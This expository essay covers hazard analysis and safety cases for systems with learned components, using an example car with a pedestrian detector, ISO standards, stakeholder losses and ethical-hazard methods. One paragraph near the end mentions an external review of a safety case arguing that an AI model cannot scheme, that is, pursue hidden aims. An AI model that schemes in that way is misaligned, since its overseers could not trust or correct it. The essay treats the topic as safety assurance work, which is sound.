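# Hazard Analysis of Unsafe Behaviour in Safety Cases for AI-Enabled Systems

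## Safety cases, hazards and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and, increasingly, road vehicles, and a regulator, an assessor or a customer reads them before relying on the system. Hazard analysis identifies the ways the system could cause injury, death or damage, which the argument must then address. When part of the system has learned its behaviour from data, as pedestrian-recognition software in a car has, analysts no longer have some of the documents they used to rely on.

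Definitions of the safety case differ little. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use nearly the same definition for machines that make decisions without direct human control. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, instead defines the safety case as the documented body of evidence that provides the argument. All three definitions tie the safety claim to a given application in a given environment, so a safety case for a car covers only a certain use of the car in certain places.

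A hypothetical passenger car drives at city speed. A learned pedestrian detector marks the people in each image from a forward-facing camera. A conventional brake controller with hand-written rules uses the detector's output to determine when to apply the brakes. A driver steers, brakes and remains in charge throughout, so the automatic braking is a backstop for when the driver has not seen someone.

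### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car slows in time for pedestrians". Evidence is something an outsider can inspect, such as the report of a braking trial. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. It usually splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a single trial or calculation can settle each one.

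Many engineers draw this structure in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body of practitioners, publishes the rules, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is their third version. A claim becomes a "goal" in a rectangle, a step of reasoning becomes a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence becomes a "solution" in a circle. In words, a fragment for the example car could read:

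- Goal 1: The automatic braking is acceptably safe on city streets.
- Strategy 1: Argue over each hazard in turn, on the assumption that the team has found all credible hazards.
- Goal 2: The car slows in time for a pedestrian in its path. (Solution 1: report of the braking trials.)

A full diagram would have more goals alongside Goal 2, one for each hazard. Anyone who draws such a diagram is claiming that the supporting goals, if true, are enough to establish the goal above them. The notation also forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. But SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and it recommends that reviewers deliberately argue against the structure while it is still being built.

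### Loss, hazard and risk

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, and a stakeholder is anyone who can suffer a loss from the system or has a say in which losses count. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for one of the main methods of hazard analysis, lists death, injury, property damage, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and leaked data as examples. For the example car, the most important losses are injury and death.

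A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. The definition separates what engineers can control from what they cannot. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near people live. The plant's engineers cannot change the wind and may have no say over where people live, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, even on a day when the wind carries the material out to sea.

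A hazard must be a state that the system's designers want to prevent. Being in flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. Brake failure is not a hazard either, because it is a cause within one component. Analysts who start with such causes tend to overlook other ways the system can reach the same dangerous state.

Two hazards of the example car are:

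- H1: The car is on course to hit a pedestrian and does not slow in time.
- H2: The car brakes hard without cause while another vehicle follows closely.

H1 threatens the pedestrian, and H2 mainly threatens the people in the two vehicles. Neither definition refers to the detector. The hazard is H1 whether the car fails to slow because the detector missed the pedestrian, the controller braked too gently, the road was icy or the driver trusted the automatic braking too much. H2 includes the following vehicle because hard braking on an empty road is little more than unpleasant, though a stricter definition might leave that vehicle out as part of the surroundings.

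Reducing one of the two hazards can also increase the other. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, examine the same difficulty in a train-door controller, where the train might depart with its doors open or the doors might stay closed in an emergency. A controller that never unlocked the doors would eliminate the first hazard but could kill people in an emergency. Likewise, a car that brakes for every shadow avoids H1 but causes H2, so a safety case that mentions only one of them can make a bad design look good.

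Others use "hazard" more loosely. The Ministry of Defence includes any item, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause injury or damage, so brake failure would count. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the misclassification of a "slow down" sign in fog a hazard, whereas Leveson and Thomas would call it a cause. The looser usage is harmless in conversation, but the narrow sense is better for analysis because it is hard to see what is missing from a list that mixes states and causes.

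Habli gives the textbook definition of risk, the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, but warns against treating the result as an objective quantity, because the quality of the training data and the way people will really use a system are hard to quantify. He defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and he regards acceptability as a social question that the affected people, or representatives they trust, need a real part in deciding. British defence projects apply the ALARP test, "as low as reasonably practicable", which weighs each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Ministry of Defence requires intolerable risks to be reduced whatever the cost. Under either approach, people can assess the risk only of hazards that someone has identified.

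### What rests on the list of hazards

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a safety assessment. Engineers then estimate the risks, devise measures against them, turn those measures into safety requirements, design to the requirements and test the result, before moving on to maintenance and certification. The tests therefore depend on which hazards the engineers identified in the first step. If the team for the example car never thinks of H2, no requirement will limit needless braking and no trial will check for it. Every goal in the diagram will still have its solution, so the argument will look complete to a reader who checks only its logic.

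Analysts search for hazards and their causes in two directions. They can start from a cause, such as a missed pedestrian, and trace its effects up to the behaviour of the whole car, or start from H1 and work down to its possible causes. Gleirscher and Carlan call the first direction inductive and the second deductive. They also describe a common weakness in safety cases, where one "solution" in the diagram refers to a large package of analysis and the reader cannot trace what the engineers did about a particular hazard.

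Strategy 1 assumes that the team has found all credible hazards. This follows SCSC's sample argument in the GSN standard, which proceeds "by appeal to elimination of all hazards" and assumes that "all credible hazards have been identified". The standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so the simplest form of a safety argument offers no support for the claim that all credible hazards have been found, even though the rest of the argument depends on it.

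Hawkins and colleagues handle that premise differently. Their top-level argument for an autonomous system includes the claim that its developers have sufficiently mitigated all hazardous scenarios, with the list of scenarios given as context. A mark on the diagram indicates that a separate argument, with its own evidence, must show that the list is good enough. This is an improvement because reviewers can challenge that argument, but it leaves open what evidence could show that a list is complete.

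The Ministry of Defence contractually requires its contractors to use a systematic process to identify all hazards from all credible causes. They must also keep a hazard log, a maintained record of the hazards, their causes, their status and the measures against them. Two of the clauses seem particularly relevant to learned components. One requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions as well as failures. The other covers novel technology and requires them to consider failure modes that nobody has seen before.

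### What changes when a component learns

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. To make the pedestrian detector, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of street images. A training procedure then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until the network's boxes match the hand-drawn ones closely enough. In the car, the network produces boxes for each new image and gives each box a confidence score. The brake controller acts on boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms, which trades H1 against H2.

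*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a system similar to the example car. The team built an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. Its detector is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which divides an image into a grid, predicts boxes and scores for every cell in a single pass, and then discards duplicates. Although the team kept the operating context (the environment, conditions and uses for which it claimed safety) as small as it could, the safety case was still large, with 34 items of evidence. The team also found that simulator images are particularly weak as negative examples, which teach a detector when there is nothing to report. That weakness is relevant to H2 for a car on a real road.

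Such a detector has no complete written specification. A conventional component has a document that sets out what it must do, but for a learned component, according to the National Academies, the training examples are the specification. No collection of images covers every possible input, so that specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the component responding smoothly, so that an input between two training examples produces a response between the two correct responses. Some learning algorithms have trouble guaranteeing this. Developers cannot solve the problem by writing a more careful specification, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Habli sees a similar gap earlier in the process, between what people want from an AI system and the specification they give its developers. Analysts normally go through a specification line by line and ask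 what happens if each line does not hold, but a learned component gives them little written specification to analyse in this way.

The detector's behaviour also depends on its training data, which a description of the software does not reveal. The detector is weaker in situations missing from the training images, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. It can also learn accidental regularities. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The detector also learns the mistakes of the people who drew the boxes. Its error rate can change even if nobody changes the software. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients, and the example car may do worse in a city where people dress differently in winter.

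Finally, engineers cannot find the detector's errors by inspecting its design. Reviewers miss many faults in large conventional programs, but a reviewer who finds a wrong comparison in the brake controller's code can work out when it will cause trouble. Reviewers cannot do the same with a neural network's parameters. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for narrow classes of disturbance, but the National Academies report that the methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Testing the detector alone is not enough. Borg and colleagues stress, following earlier research, that many safety violations appear only when the model runs inside a working system. Missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter if the detector finds her in the next, but a run of misses at the wrong moment is hazard H1.

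A car's detector that misses a man in dark clothes at dusk may be working exactly as its makers built it. Engineers call such a shortfall a functional insufficiency. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and that designers should plan on imperfect perception. For the hazard analyst, what the car does on the road and who it could harm is therefore a better starting point than a list of parts that might fail.

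### What the analysis links

The analysis connects hazards, stakeholders, functions and types of behaviour. It includes hazards because the safety case claims that they are controlled. It includes stakeholders because a state of the car is hazardous only if it could harm someone, and the states that could harm the pedestrian ahead differ from those that could harm the driver behind. Functions specify what the car should do and when, which the analyst must know to judge whether it braked "in time" or "without cause". Types of behaviour, such as braking late, too weakly, unprompted or not at all, let the analyst look for danger without first knowing how the detector fails.

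## Unsafe behaviour told apart from failure, error and harm

The example car could hit a pedestrian even though its detector, controller and brakes all did what their specifications required. Most people would call this a failure, but an engineer might not. Fault, error, failure, unsafe behaviour and harm are distinct, and some can occur without the others. An analyst who looks only for failures will therefore miss some dangers that a search for unsafe behaviour would find.

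### Fault, error and failure

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats faults, errors and failures as the threats to dependability, and Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, show them as a chain. A fault is a defect that can lie dormant, such as a wrong comparison in the brake controller's code. When something activates the fault, it causes an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. A failure occurs when the error propagates until the system stops delivering what it should. The failure of one part can then cause a fault in the larger system that depends on it.

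Other engineers order these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses an international software engineering vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. The vocabulary defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or the inability to perform it within specified limits. Under this definition, engineers can identify a failure only by comparing the behaviour with a requirement.

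An error does not always need a specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, quote the definition in ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctioning electronics in cars, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. A learned component often has no specification, so its output has to be compared with the truth instead. This works for pedestrian detection because people can usually agree on whether an image contains a pedestrian. An error of the pedestrian detector is therefore a mismatch between its boxes and the people who are there.

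This works less well for components that predict or plan. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that neither task has a ground truth. A prediction should reflect the range of plausible futures. If a component rules out a turn that another car might well make, it has made an error, even if the car then drives straight on.

### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. Its companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers systems that can endanger people even when nothing in them is broken. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, or a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's short range or a slow processor. Either one counts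 only if it can contribute to dangerous behaviour in some circumstances. Until someone has established that it can, it is called a "potential" insufficiency.

ISO 21448 also sets out how an insufficiency leads to harm. In the example car, the chain could run as follows:

1. At dusk, a man in dark clothes steps into the road in front of a dark hedge. This combination of circumstances is the triggering condition.
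2. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the detector's weakness with dark clothing in poor light.
3. The detector draws no box around the man. The standard's name for a wrong output of this kind from one element is an "output insufficiency".
4. The brake controller receives no box and does not brake. The car as a whole now shows hazardous behaviour.
5. The man is in the car's path, so the lack of braking can injure him. Hazardous behaviour in a scenario where it can do harm is a "hazardous event".
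6. The driver does not brake or steer away in time, the man does not jump clear, and the car hits him. Only this last step is harm.

Different circumstances matter at different steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that an obstacle's colour can affect what a camera-based system detects, but not whether a lack of braking leads to a crash. Road friction affects the crash but not the camera image, while the man's presence affects both.

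The chain can also stop at any step. The driver might brake, or a second sensor might detect the man, so that the detector's weakness is dangerous only when combined with a weakness in the other sensor. ISO classes the surrounding scenario and the lack of human control as contributing factors, and treats the vehicle's behaviour as the source of the harm. A driver who could have prevented the crash therefore does not make the car's behaviour safe.

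People can also contribute to harm by misusing the system. ISO distinguishes direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, from indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while a driver-assistance system steers. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition. Indirect misuse removes the person who would have corrected the dangerous behaviour, but does not cause that behaviour. If the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the system can neither prevent it nor detect and mitigate it, that inability also results from a functional insufficiency. In ISO's example of a motorway assistant with a camera that watches the driver, harm requires an inattentive driver, a triggering condition that stops the camera from detecting the inattention, and another that sends the car on a wrong path.

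The standard's "hazardous behaviour" is close to unsafe behaviour, but the definition of unsafe behaviour includes the context, which ISO adds a step later, at the hazardous event. The context matters because a car spends most of any journey not braking, and this is unsafe only when someone is in the way. Hazard H1, in which the car is on course to hit a pedestrian and does not slow in time, also includes the pedestrian, so it is closer to ISO's hazardous event than to its hazard.

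ISO adapted its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262, changing "malfunctioning" to "hazardous". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) interprets the change as shifting emphasis to dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The new wording is somewhat circular, because it defines a hazard as potential for harm from hazardous behaviour, but it allows a car in perfect working order to count as hazardous.

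### The chain inside a learned component

ISO 21448 applies to cars with or without learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the chain into the AI element. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that an AI system here means any element that uses one or more AI models, which is a much narrower definition than the one in the European Union's AI Act. Under the narrower definition, the example car's detector is an AI system, but its hand-written brake controller is not.

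*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) quotes the central clause. In that clause, an AI triggering condition sets off either a fault or a functional insufficiency, the component produces an "AI error", and that error can spread through the rest of the AI system. Compared with ISO 21448, the clause adds a stage inside the element and treats faults and insufficiencies as causes of the same kind of result. For example, a corrupted parameter in memory and a shortage of dusk images in the training data can both cause the same AI error, a missing box around the man in dark clothes.

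The extended chain also includes the causes of a model's wrong outputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces these outputs to insufficiencies that certain inputs uncover, and the insufficiencies to limits in the training data or the model's architecture. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal. The gap exists from the start, but it endangers nobody until such an animal is on the road and the model misses it.

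ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the existing vehicle standards, so it can help a team explain how a detector could contribute to H1 but not discover H1 in the first place. The chain may change, because ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the detector misses a woman walking along the far pavement, away from the road. This is an error, but the car behaves as it would have if the detector had marked her, because it has no reason to brake for her. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that even an error about someone in the car's path can be harmless if it is brief, because the car can make up for it by braking harder a moment later. A count of the detector's errors is therefore a poor measure of danger. A harmless miss is still worth recording, because the same weakness could make the detector miss someone in the road.

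A system can also meet its specification and still endanger people. In one of ISO's examples, a car with adaptive cruise control gets too close to the vehicle in front because the system's specification is incomplete. The software does what its developers specified, so nothing has failed under the strict definition, but the car's behaviour is unsafe.

Requirements for learned components can have a subtler version of this problem, because they usually set a success rate. In a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) requires a stop-sign detector to find signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins derives such figures from the number of frames the car needs for each sign, but a test team might average the result over all signs. If each sign were visible for the same number of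 frames, a detector that missed one sign in twenty in every frame and found the others in every frame would score 95% and pass, although the car could drive through the stop signs it missed.

Advice is harder to classify, because it does nothing until somebody acts on it. For example, a hospital program might recommend ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a clinician might order that dose. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but its treatment of drivers suggests part of an answer, which is that a system's behaviour can be unsafe even if a person could have stopped the harm. The analogy is imperfect because a car moves towards a pedestrian whether or not the driver reacts, while the program can affect the patient only through the clinician.

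Whether a program's wrong advice about a drug counts as unsafe behaviour or as an error depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the program alone, the advice is its behaviour, and is unsafe if clinicians working as they normally do would follow it. If the system includes the clinician, the advice is an error inside it and ordering the drug is the unsafe behaviour. Either boundary can work if the safety case states it and keeps to it. Either way, the analyst has to consider what happens when a clinician who should check every dose stops checking after months of good advice. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system, and such misuse seems at least as foreseeable as a driver falling asleep. The advice is just as unsafe if a pharmacist catches the mistake and the patient comes to no harm.

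In the last case, the example car's specification requires braking for pedestrians but does not mention people in wheelchairs. The people who labelled the training images left wheelchair users out, and the car does not brake for one. The detector has erred if "pedestrian" means any person in the road, but not if it means a person on foot. It is also unclear whether the car has failed, because no requirement covers the situation. Its behaviour is still unsafe, because it is about to injure someone. H1 has the same gap, as it refers only to a pedestrian, and the analyst can close it only by going back to the loss, which is injury to a person. ISO calls the gap in the specification an insufficiency of specification, and gives the example of an uncommon road sign that nobody wrote into the requirements.

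### Why a list of failures is not enough

These cases support a general argument against relying on failure-based analysis for learned components. It has four premises:

1. Failure-based analysis looks for ways in which a part can depart from its specification.
2. Such an analysis covers every danger only if the system is safe whenever all its parts meet their specifications.
3. The specification of a learned component leaves open what the component should do in many of the situations it will meet.
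4. In some of those situations, the component's output will make the whole system behave unsafely.

It follows that failure-based analysis, on its own, misses some unsafe behaviour.

The dependence on safe specifications is little disputed. ISO acknowledges that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* treats incomplete requirements and technical limitations as generally outside that standard's scope. The assumption may be reasonable for a simple part in a controlled setting, such as a brake valve, because a team can list what the part must do and check the list.

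The claim that a learned component's specification has large gaps is well supported for a pedestrian detector, whose specification, according to the National Academies, consists of its training examples. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, reaches a similar view by considering safety arguments, which traditionally rely on proof that a system operates deterministically and is safe across all its functions. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) finds that developers of AI will need alternative arguments. But the claim does not hold for every learned component. Under ISO/PAS 8800, applying ISO 26262 in the ordinary way is sufficient for some AI technology. An example might be a small model with two or three inputs, whose whole range engineers can check.

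The analyst cannot tell from the definitions whether any of the gaps are dangerous, because that depends on the system. But one dangerous gap is enough for the argument, and a car that encounters strangers in every kind of weather and clothing will almost certainly have one.

The adaptive cruise control that follows too closely need not contain a learned component, so failure-based analysis already had a gap before learning widened it. That analysis is still useful, because cameras lose power and memory chips corrupt data. Hawkins sets aside hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform only on the assumption that somebody addresses them elsewhere.

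### If "failure" meant more

Defenders of failure-based analysis can reject the first premise, because they need not measure failure against a written specification. If a failure is any departure from what the system ought to do, the cruise control that follows too closely has failed, and so has the car that does not brake for a wheelchair user. The gap in the specification is then a fault that the developers introduced, and the chain of fault, error and failure accounts for both cases. ISO concedes in ISO 21448 that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.

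Engineers already work this way. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe specification gaps and performance limits as a source of "safety faults". They treat hazardous behaviour as a failure of the driving system and adapt fault trees, a classic failure-analysis tool, to trace it back to patterns of error over time. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* likewise builds on the model by Avizienis and colleagues, replacing faults with insufficiencies. Teams that adopt the broad definition can therefore keep much of their training and many of their tools.

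But under the broad definition, engineers no longer have a document that makes failures easy to recognise. An engineer can compare a brake valve with its data sheet without knowing anything about pedestrians. To decide whether a car "ought" to have braked for a shape at the roadside, she needs to know who could be hurt, in what circumstances, and how much needless braking the people behind can tolerate. She has to identify the unsafe behaviour before she can call it a failure. The broad definition is therefore compatible with the argument's conclusion, because analysts can classify the hard cases as failures only by doing the extra work that the argument supports.

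Calling every unsafe behaviour a failure also hides differences that affect the remedy. A garage can replace a broken camera, but a detector that cannot detect people in dark clothing at dusk needs different training data, another sensor or a ban on use after sunset. Adding an identical detector would probably not help, because it would miss the same people. ISO gives this reason for separating functional insufficiencies from faults, since the measures against functional insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those in ISO 26262. A team can call both failures without much damage if its hazard log records whether something broke, the specification had a gap or the technology reached its limit.

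## Stakeholders and the losses they can suffer

No requirement for the example car mentions wheelchair users. To find such gaps before an accident, analysts list the people the system could harm and what each could lose, then write down the hazards.

### Who could suffer harm

Users are the people the system serves, and operators are the people who run it. In the example car, the driver is both. In a hospital, the clinician who runs a dosing program is its operator, and the patient who takes the drug is its user. Bystanders are near the system but didn't choose to use it, like the pedestrian ahead and the people in the car behind. Other people are never near the system but are affected by its decisions, such as an applicant who loses a welfare payment after a program advises against paying it. Society can also lose things that belong to nobody in particular, such as clean air or streets where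 people feel able to walk.

Bystanders are easy to leave out of a hazard analysis because they rarely take part in it. The *STPA Handbook* requires stakeholders to identify the losses before any analysis begins, but adds that management, government regulations or customers may define them. A pedestrian is neither a manager nor a customer of the company that built the car, so she depends on a regulator or an engineer to consider her losses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls for developers to combine their scoping work with meaningful input from outsiders.

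The list also needs a limit. The same proceedings mention the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue as an example of how hard it is to settle a system's scope. Exhaust fumes harm people, but an analyst of the automatic braking can leave them out because the braking hardly changes them. The author of a safety case for the whole car would need a better reason to exclude them.

### From stakeholders to losses

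The handbook suggests that analysts first identify the stakeholders, then have them state what they value or want from the system, and then turn each value or goal into a loss. For example, a pedestrian values her life and health, so the loss is death or injury. A driver wants to get to work, so the loss is a failure of transport.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, names four losses for cars. Adapted to the example car, they are:

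- L1: A person dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: A vehicle or other property suffers damage.
- L3: The car fails to provide transport.
- L4: Customers lose confidence in the car.

| Stakeholder | What they have at stake | Losses | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, on foot or in a wheelchair | Life and health | L1 | H1 |
| Driver and passengers | Life and health, the car, the journey, confidence in the car | L1, L2, L3, L4 | H1, H2 |
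| Occupants of the following car | Life and health, their own car, their journey | L1, L2, L3 | H2 |
| Manufacturer | Reputation and sales | L4 | H1, H2 |

None of these losses refers to the detector, because a loss should not refer to a component or a cause. After each hazard, the analyst lists the losses it can lead to, so the entry for needless hard braking would end "[L1, L2, L3, L4]". If a hazard leads to no loss, either it does not belong on the list or the team has forgotten a stakeholder. Once the stakeholders have ranked the losses, the team can use these links to rank the hazards.

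The handbook advises analysts to document any loss they deliberately exclude. The example team might exclude L4 on the grounds that a safety case is not about customer satisfaction. A reader could then reasonably challenge that decision, because a minor loss to one stakeholder can put another in danger. A driver who is tired of needless braking may switch off the automatic braking, leaving the pedestrian without that backstop.

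### How the choice changes the result

If the team counts only the pedestrian as a stakeholder, braking will never appear harmful, and every reduction in the detector's confidence threshold will look like an improvement. H2 will not qualify as a hazard, because it leads to no loss that the team recognises. A team that adds the driver but forgets the traffic behind may still record needless braking as only a nuisance.

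A hazard analysis can also overlook stakeholders by grouping them with others. "Pedestrians" covers people on foot and people in wheelchairs, and a single detection rate for all of them can look good while the detector works badly for the smaller group. In an invented test with 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs, a detector misses 99 of the 9,900 people on foot (1%) and 50 of the 100 wheelchair users. Its overall detection rate is 98.5%. After retraining, it misses only 50 people on foot but 80 wheelchair users. The overall rate rises to 98.7%, so a team that looks only at that rate would approve the change, even though the detector now misses more wheelchair users.

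Separate results for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone knows which groups to separate. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that legal lists of protected characteristics, such as gender, are often too coarse, because the people a system treats badly may share a combination of characteristics. It describes a method that scores each data sample by how common it is. This score correlates with the chance that the model will misclassify the sample. Developers examine the unusual samples for shared features, then collect or generate more samples like these.

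The method could help the example team to find wheelchair users among the training images, but only if the images include some. Otherwise the team has to get the idea of considering wheelchair users from another source, and a list of stakeholders is an obvious one. Habli and colleagues also suggest showing the score to the user while the system runs, so that the user can allow for a doubtful result. That may suit a doctor reading a scan, but a driver with a second to react could not use the score.

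### Whether ethical and psychological harms belong in a safety case

Few people would dispute that injury is a loss, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports considerable debate about the widening scope of safety engineering, which covers physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. For the example car, a wider list of losses could include a driver's lasting distress after hitting someone, the loss of privacy for people the car's camera films, and the unfairness of a detector that protects some pedestrians better than others.

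Habli and colleagues at the University of York argue for inclusion. Their BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument is a template in Goal Structuring Notation with an ethics argument at the top. Arguments about the safety of each system support the ethics argument, and arguments about each AI model support those in turn. The ethics argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just.

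Its central claim, about justice, is that the system's benefits, the tolerable risk that remains and the tolerable limits on people's autonomy must be fairly distributed across everyone affected. Supporting claims include that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. These claims may be hard to support for the example car. Pedestrians bear the risk of H1 but gain from the automatic braking, while the occupants of the following car bear the risk of H2 and gain almost nothing, except when they are pedestrians themselves.

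Habli and colleagues give three reasons for putting safety inside an ethical argument:

- Avoiding harm is itself an ethical duty.
- Claims about safety depend on other ethical claims. If a safety case relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes, that person must be free to overrule it, so a failure to respect autonomy weakens the safety argument.
- Ethical principles often conflict, and somebody has to justify the compromise. A camera that watches the driver could make the example car safer, for instance, but the driver would lose some privacy.

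One can object that a wider scope makes the safety claim less clear. A braking trial can refute the claim that a car slows in time for pedestrians, but no comparable trial can refute the claim that it distributes its risks fairly. If one document argues for both, good evidence about benefits or consultation may distract readers from poor evidence about braking, and a reviewer with expertise in stopping distances may have to judge fairness as well.

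*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* classes "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, as a kind of system requirement. It argues that developers who equate alignment with safety excuse themselves from the task of preventing harm. A broad ethical claim could be misused in the same way, as a substitute for evidence that nobody will be harmed.

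The York template answers part of the objection. Its safety arguments are separate modules, so a reviewer can still find the claim about braking and reject it. The template also refers to "tolerable" risk, which seems to mean that benefits elsewhere cannot excuse an intolerable danger. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Until there are more, engineers will have trouble testing the claims at the top of the diagram.

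A narrow scope can still be unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review of a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden aims of its own. The case covered only "severe harm" but did not define the term or justify leaving out lesser harms. The reviewers held that a safety case must fully define the property it claims before outsiders can review it. They had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Their criticism supports the demand for a precise claim, but it also counts against narrowing a claim without giving a reason.

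In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety as a research field should include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from bias, loss of privacy and economic disruption. They answer the worry that this definition covers everything by saying that some questions, such as those about power and legitimacy, are not naturally questions about harm. This answer is reasonable for a research field, which loses little by being broad. It does not settle what belongs in a safety case, because a reviewer has to decide whether to accept each claim in it.

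The disputed harms also differ in how easily they fit the definition of a loss. The injury to the wheelchair user whom the car misses is already covered by L1, so it needs no ethics argument. Psychological harm also fits the definition, though it may be hard to measure. Fairness fits less well because unfairness appears only when many encounters with different people are compared, so the car is never in an "unfair" state that engineers could prevent. It is better to argue for fairness as a separate claim with its own evidence than to add it to the list of hazards, and the separate modules of the York template allow for this.

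### Guide words for ethical hazards

Anyone who does want to analyse ethical harms needs a way to find them. According to Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, no established method exists and the law does not require one, so teams do the work ad hoc if they do it at all. Menon and Rainer propose a family of techniques called X-HAZOP, based on the HAZOP study, in which a team applies guide words such as "late" to each part of a design. One member of the family, CHAZOP (Creative HAZOP), is for analysing stories, including the short accounts of use that software designers write. Another, EHAZOP (Ethical HAZOP), is for finding ethical hazards, and works roughly as follows:

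1. The team chooses a function of the system or one of its characteristics, such as its physical design or its degree of autonomy.
2. A facilitator combines it with a guide word: early, late, never, as well as, reverse, more, less or opposite.
3. The team turns the combination into a "what if" question about the user's expectations, such as "What if this function had less autonomy than the user expects?"
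4. The team discusses who could suffer as a result, and how.

EHAZOP compares the system with what people expect of it. Menon and Rainer chose this baseline because they judge ethical hazards from the stakeholder's point of view, and someone who believes a system is biased can suffer harm even if it is not. But people who already expect poor treatment may report no gap between expectation and reality. The definitions of the guide words also refer mainly to users. The example team would have to extend them to passers-by to ask "What if the camera recorded more than a pedestrian expects?" This question raises the issue of privacy for people who never agreed to appear in the camera's images.

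Menon and Rainer tested EHAZOP on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen that moves around and directs its gaze at people. Five participants with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis met at the University of Hertfordshire. The guide word "more" led them to identify loss of privacy, lack of informed consent, dehumanisation, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. "Opposite", alone or combined with autonomy, led them to identify deception, loss of trust, disrespect for cultural differences and "lack of associative control", meaning that the robot's response to an activity changes what the user associates with that activity. Menon and Rainer report that typical lists of ethical hazards do not include lack of associative control or erosion of confidence.

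This workshop was a proof of concept. The participants ran out of time before they had tried every combination, and they were not described as people who would need such a robot. They believed they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but no comparison group tried the task without it. They found the discussion after the guide words more useful than any other part, so the guide words may matter mainly for starting discussion. Menon and Rainer had not yet fully analysed the results of another EHAZOP workshop with school students. They had also tried CHAZOP on fiction with 11 participants, most of whom thought it helped their creativity, but that is not evidence that EHAZOP finds hazards.

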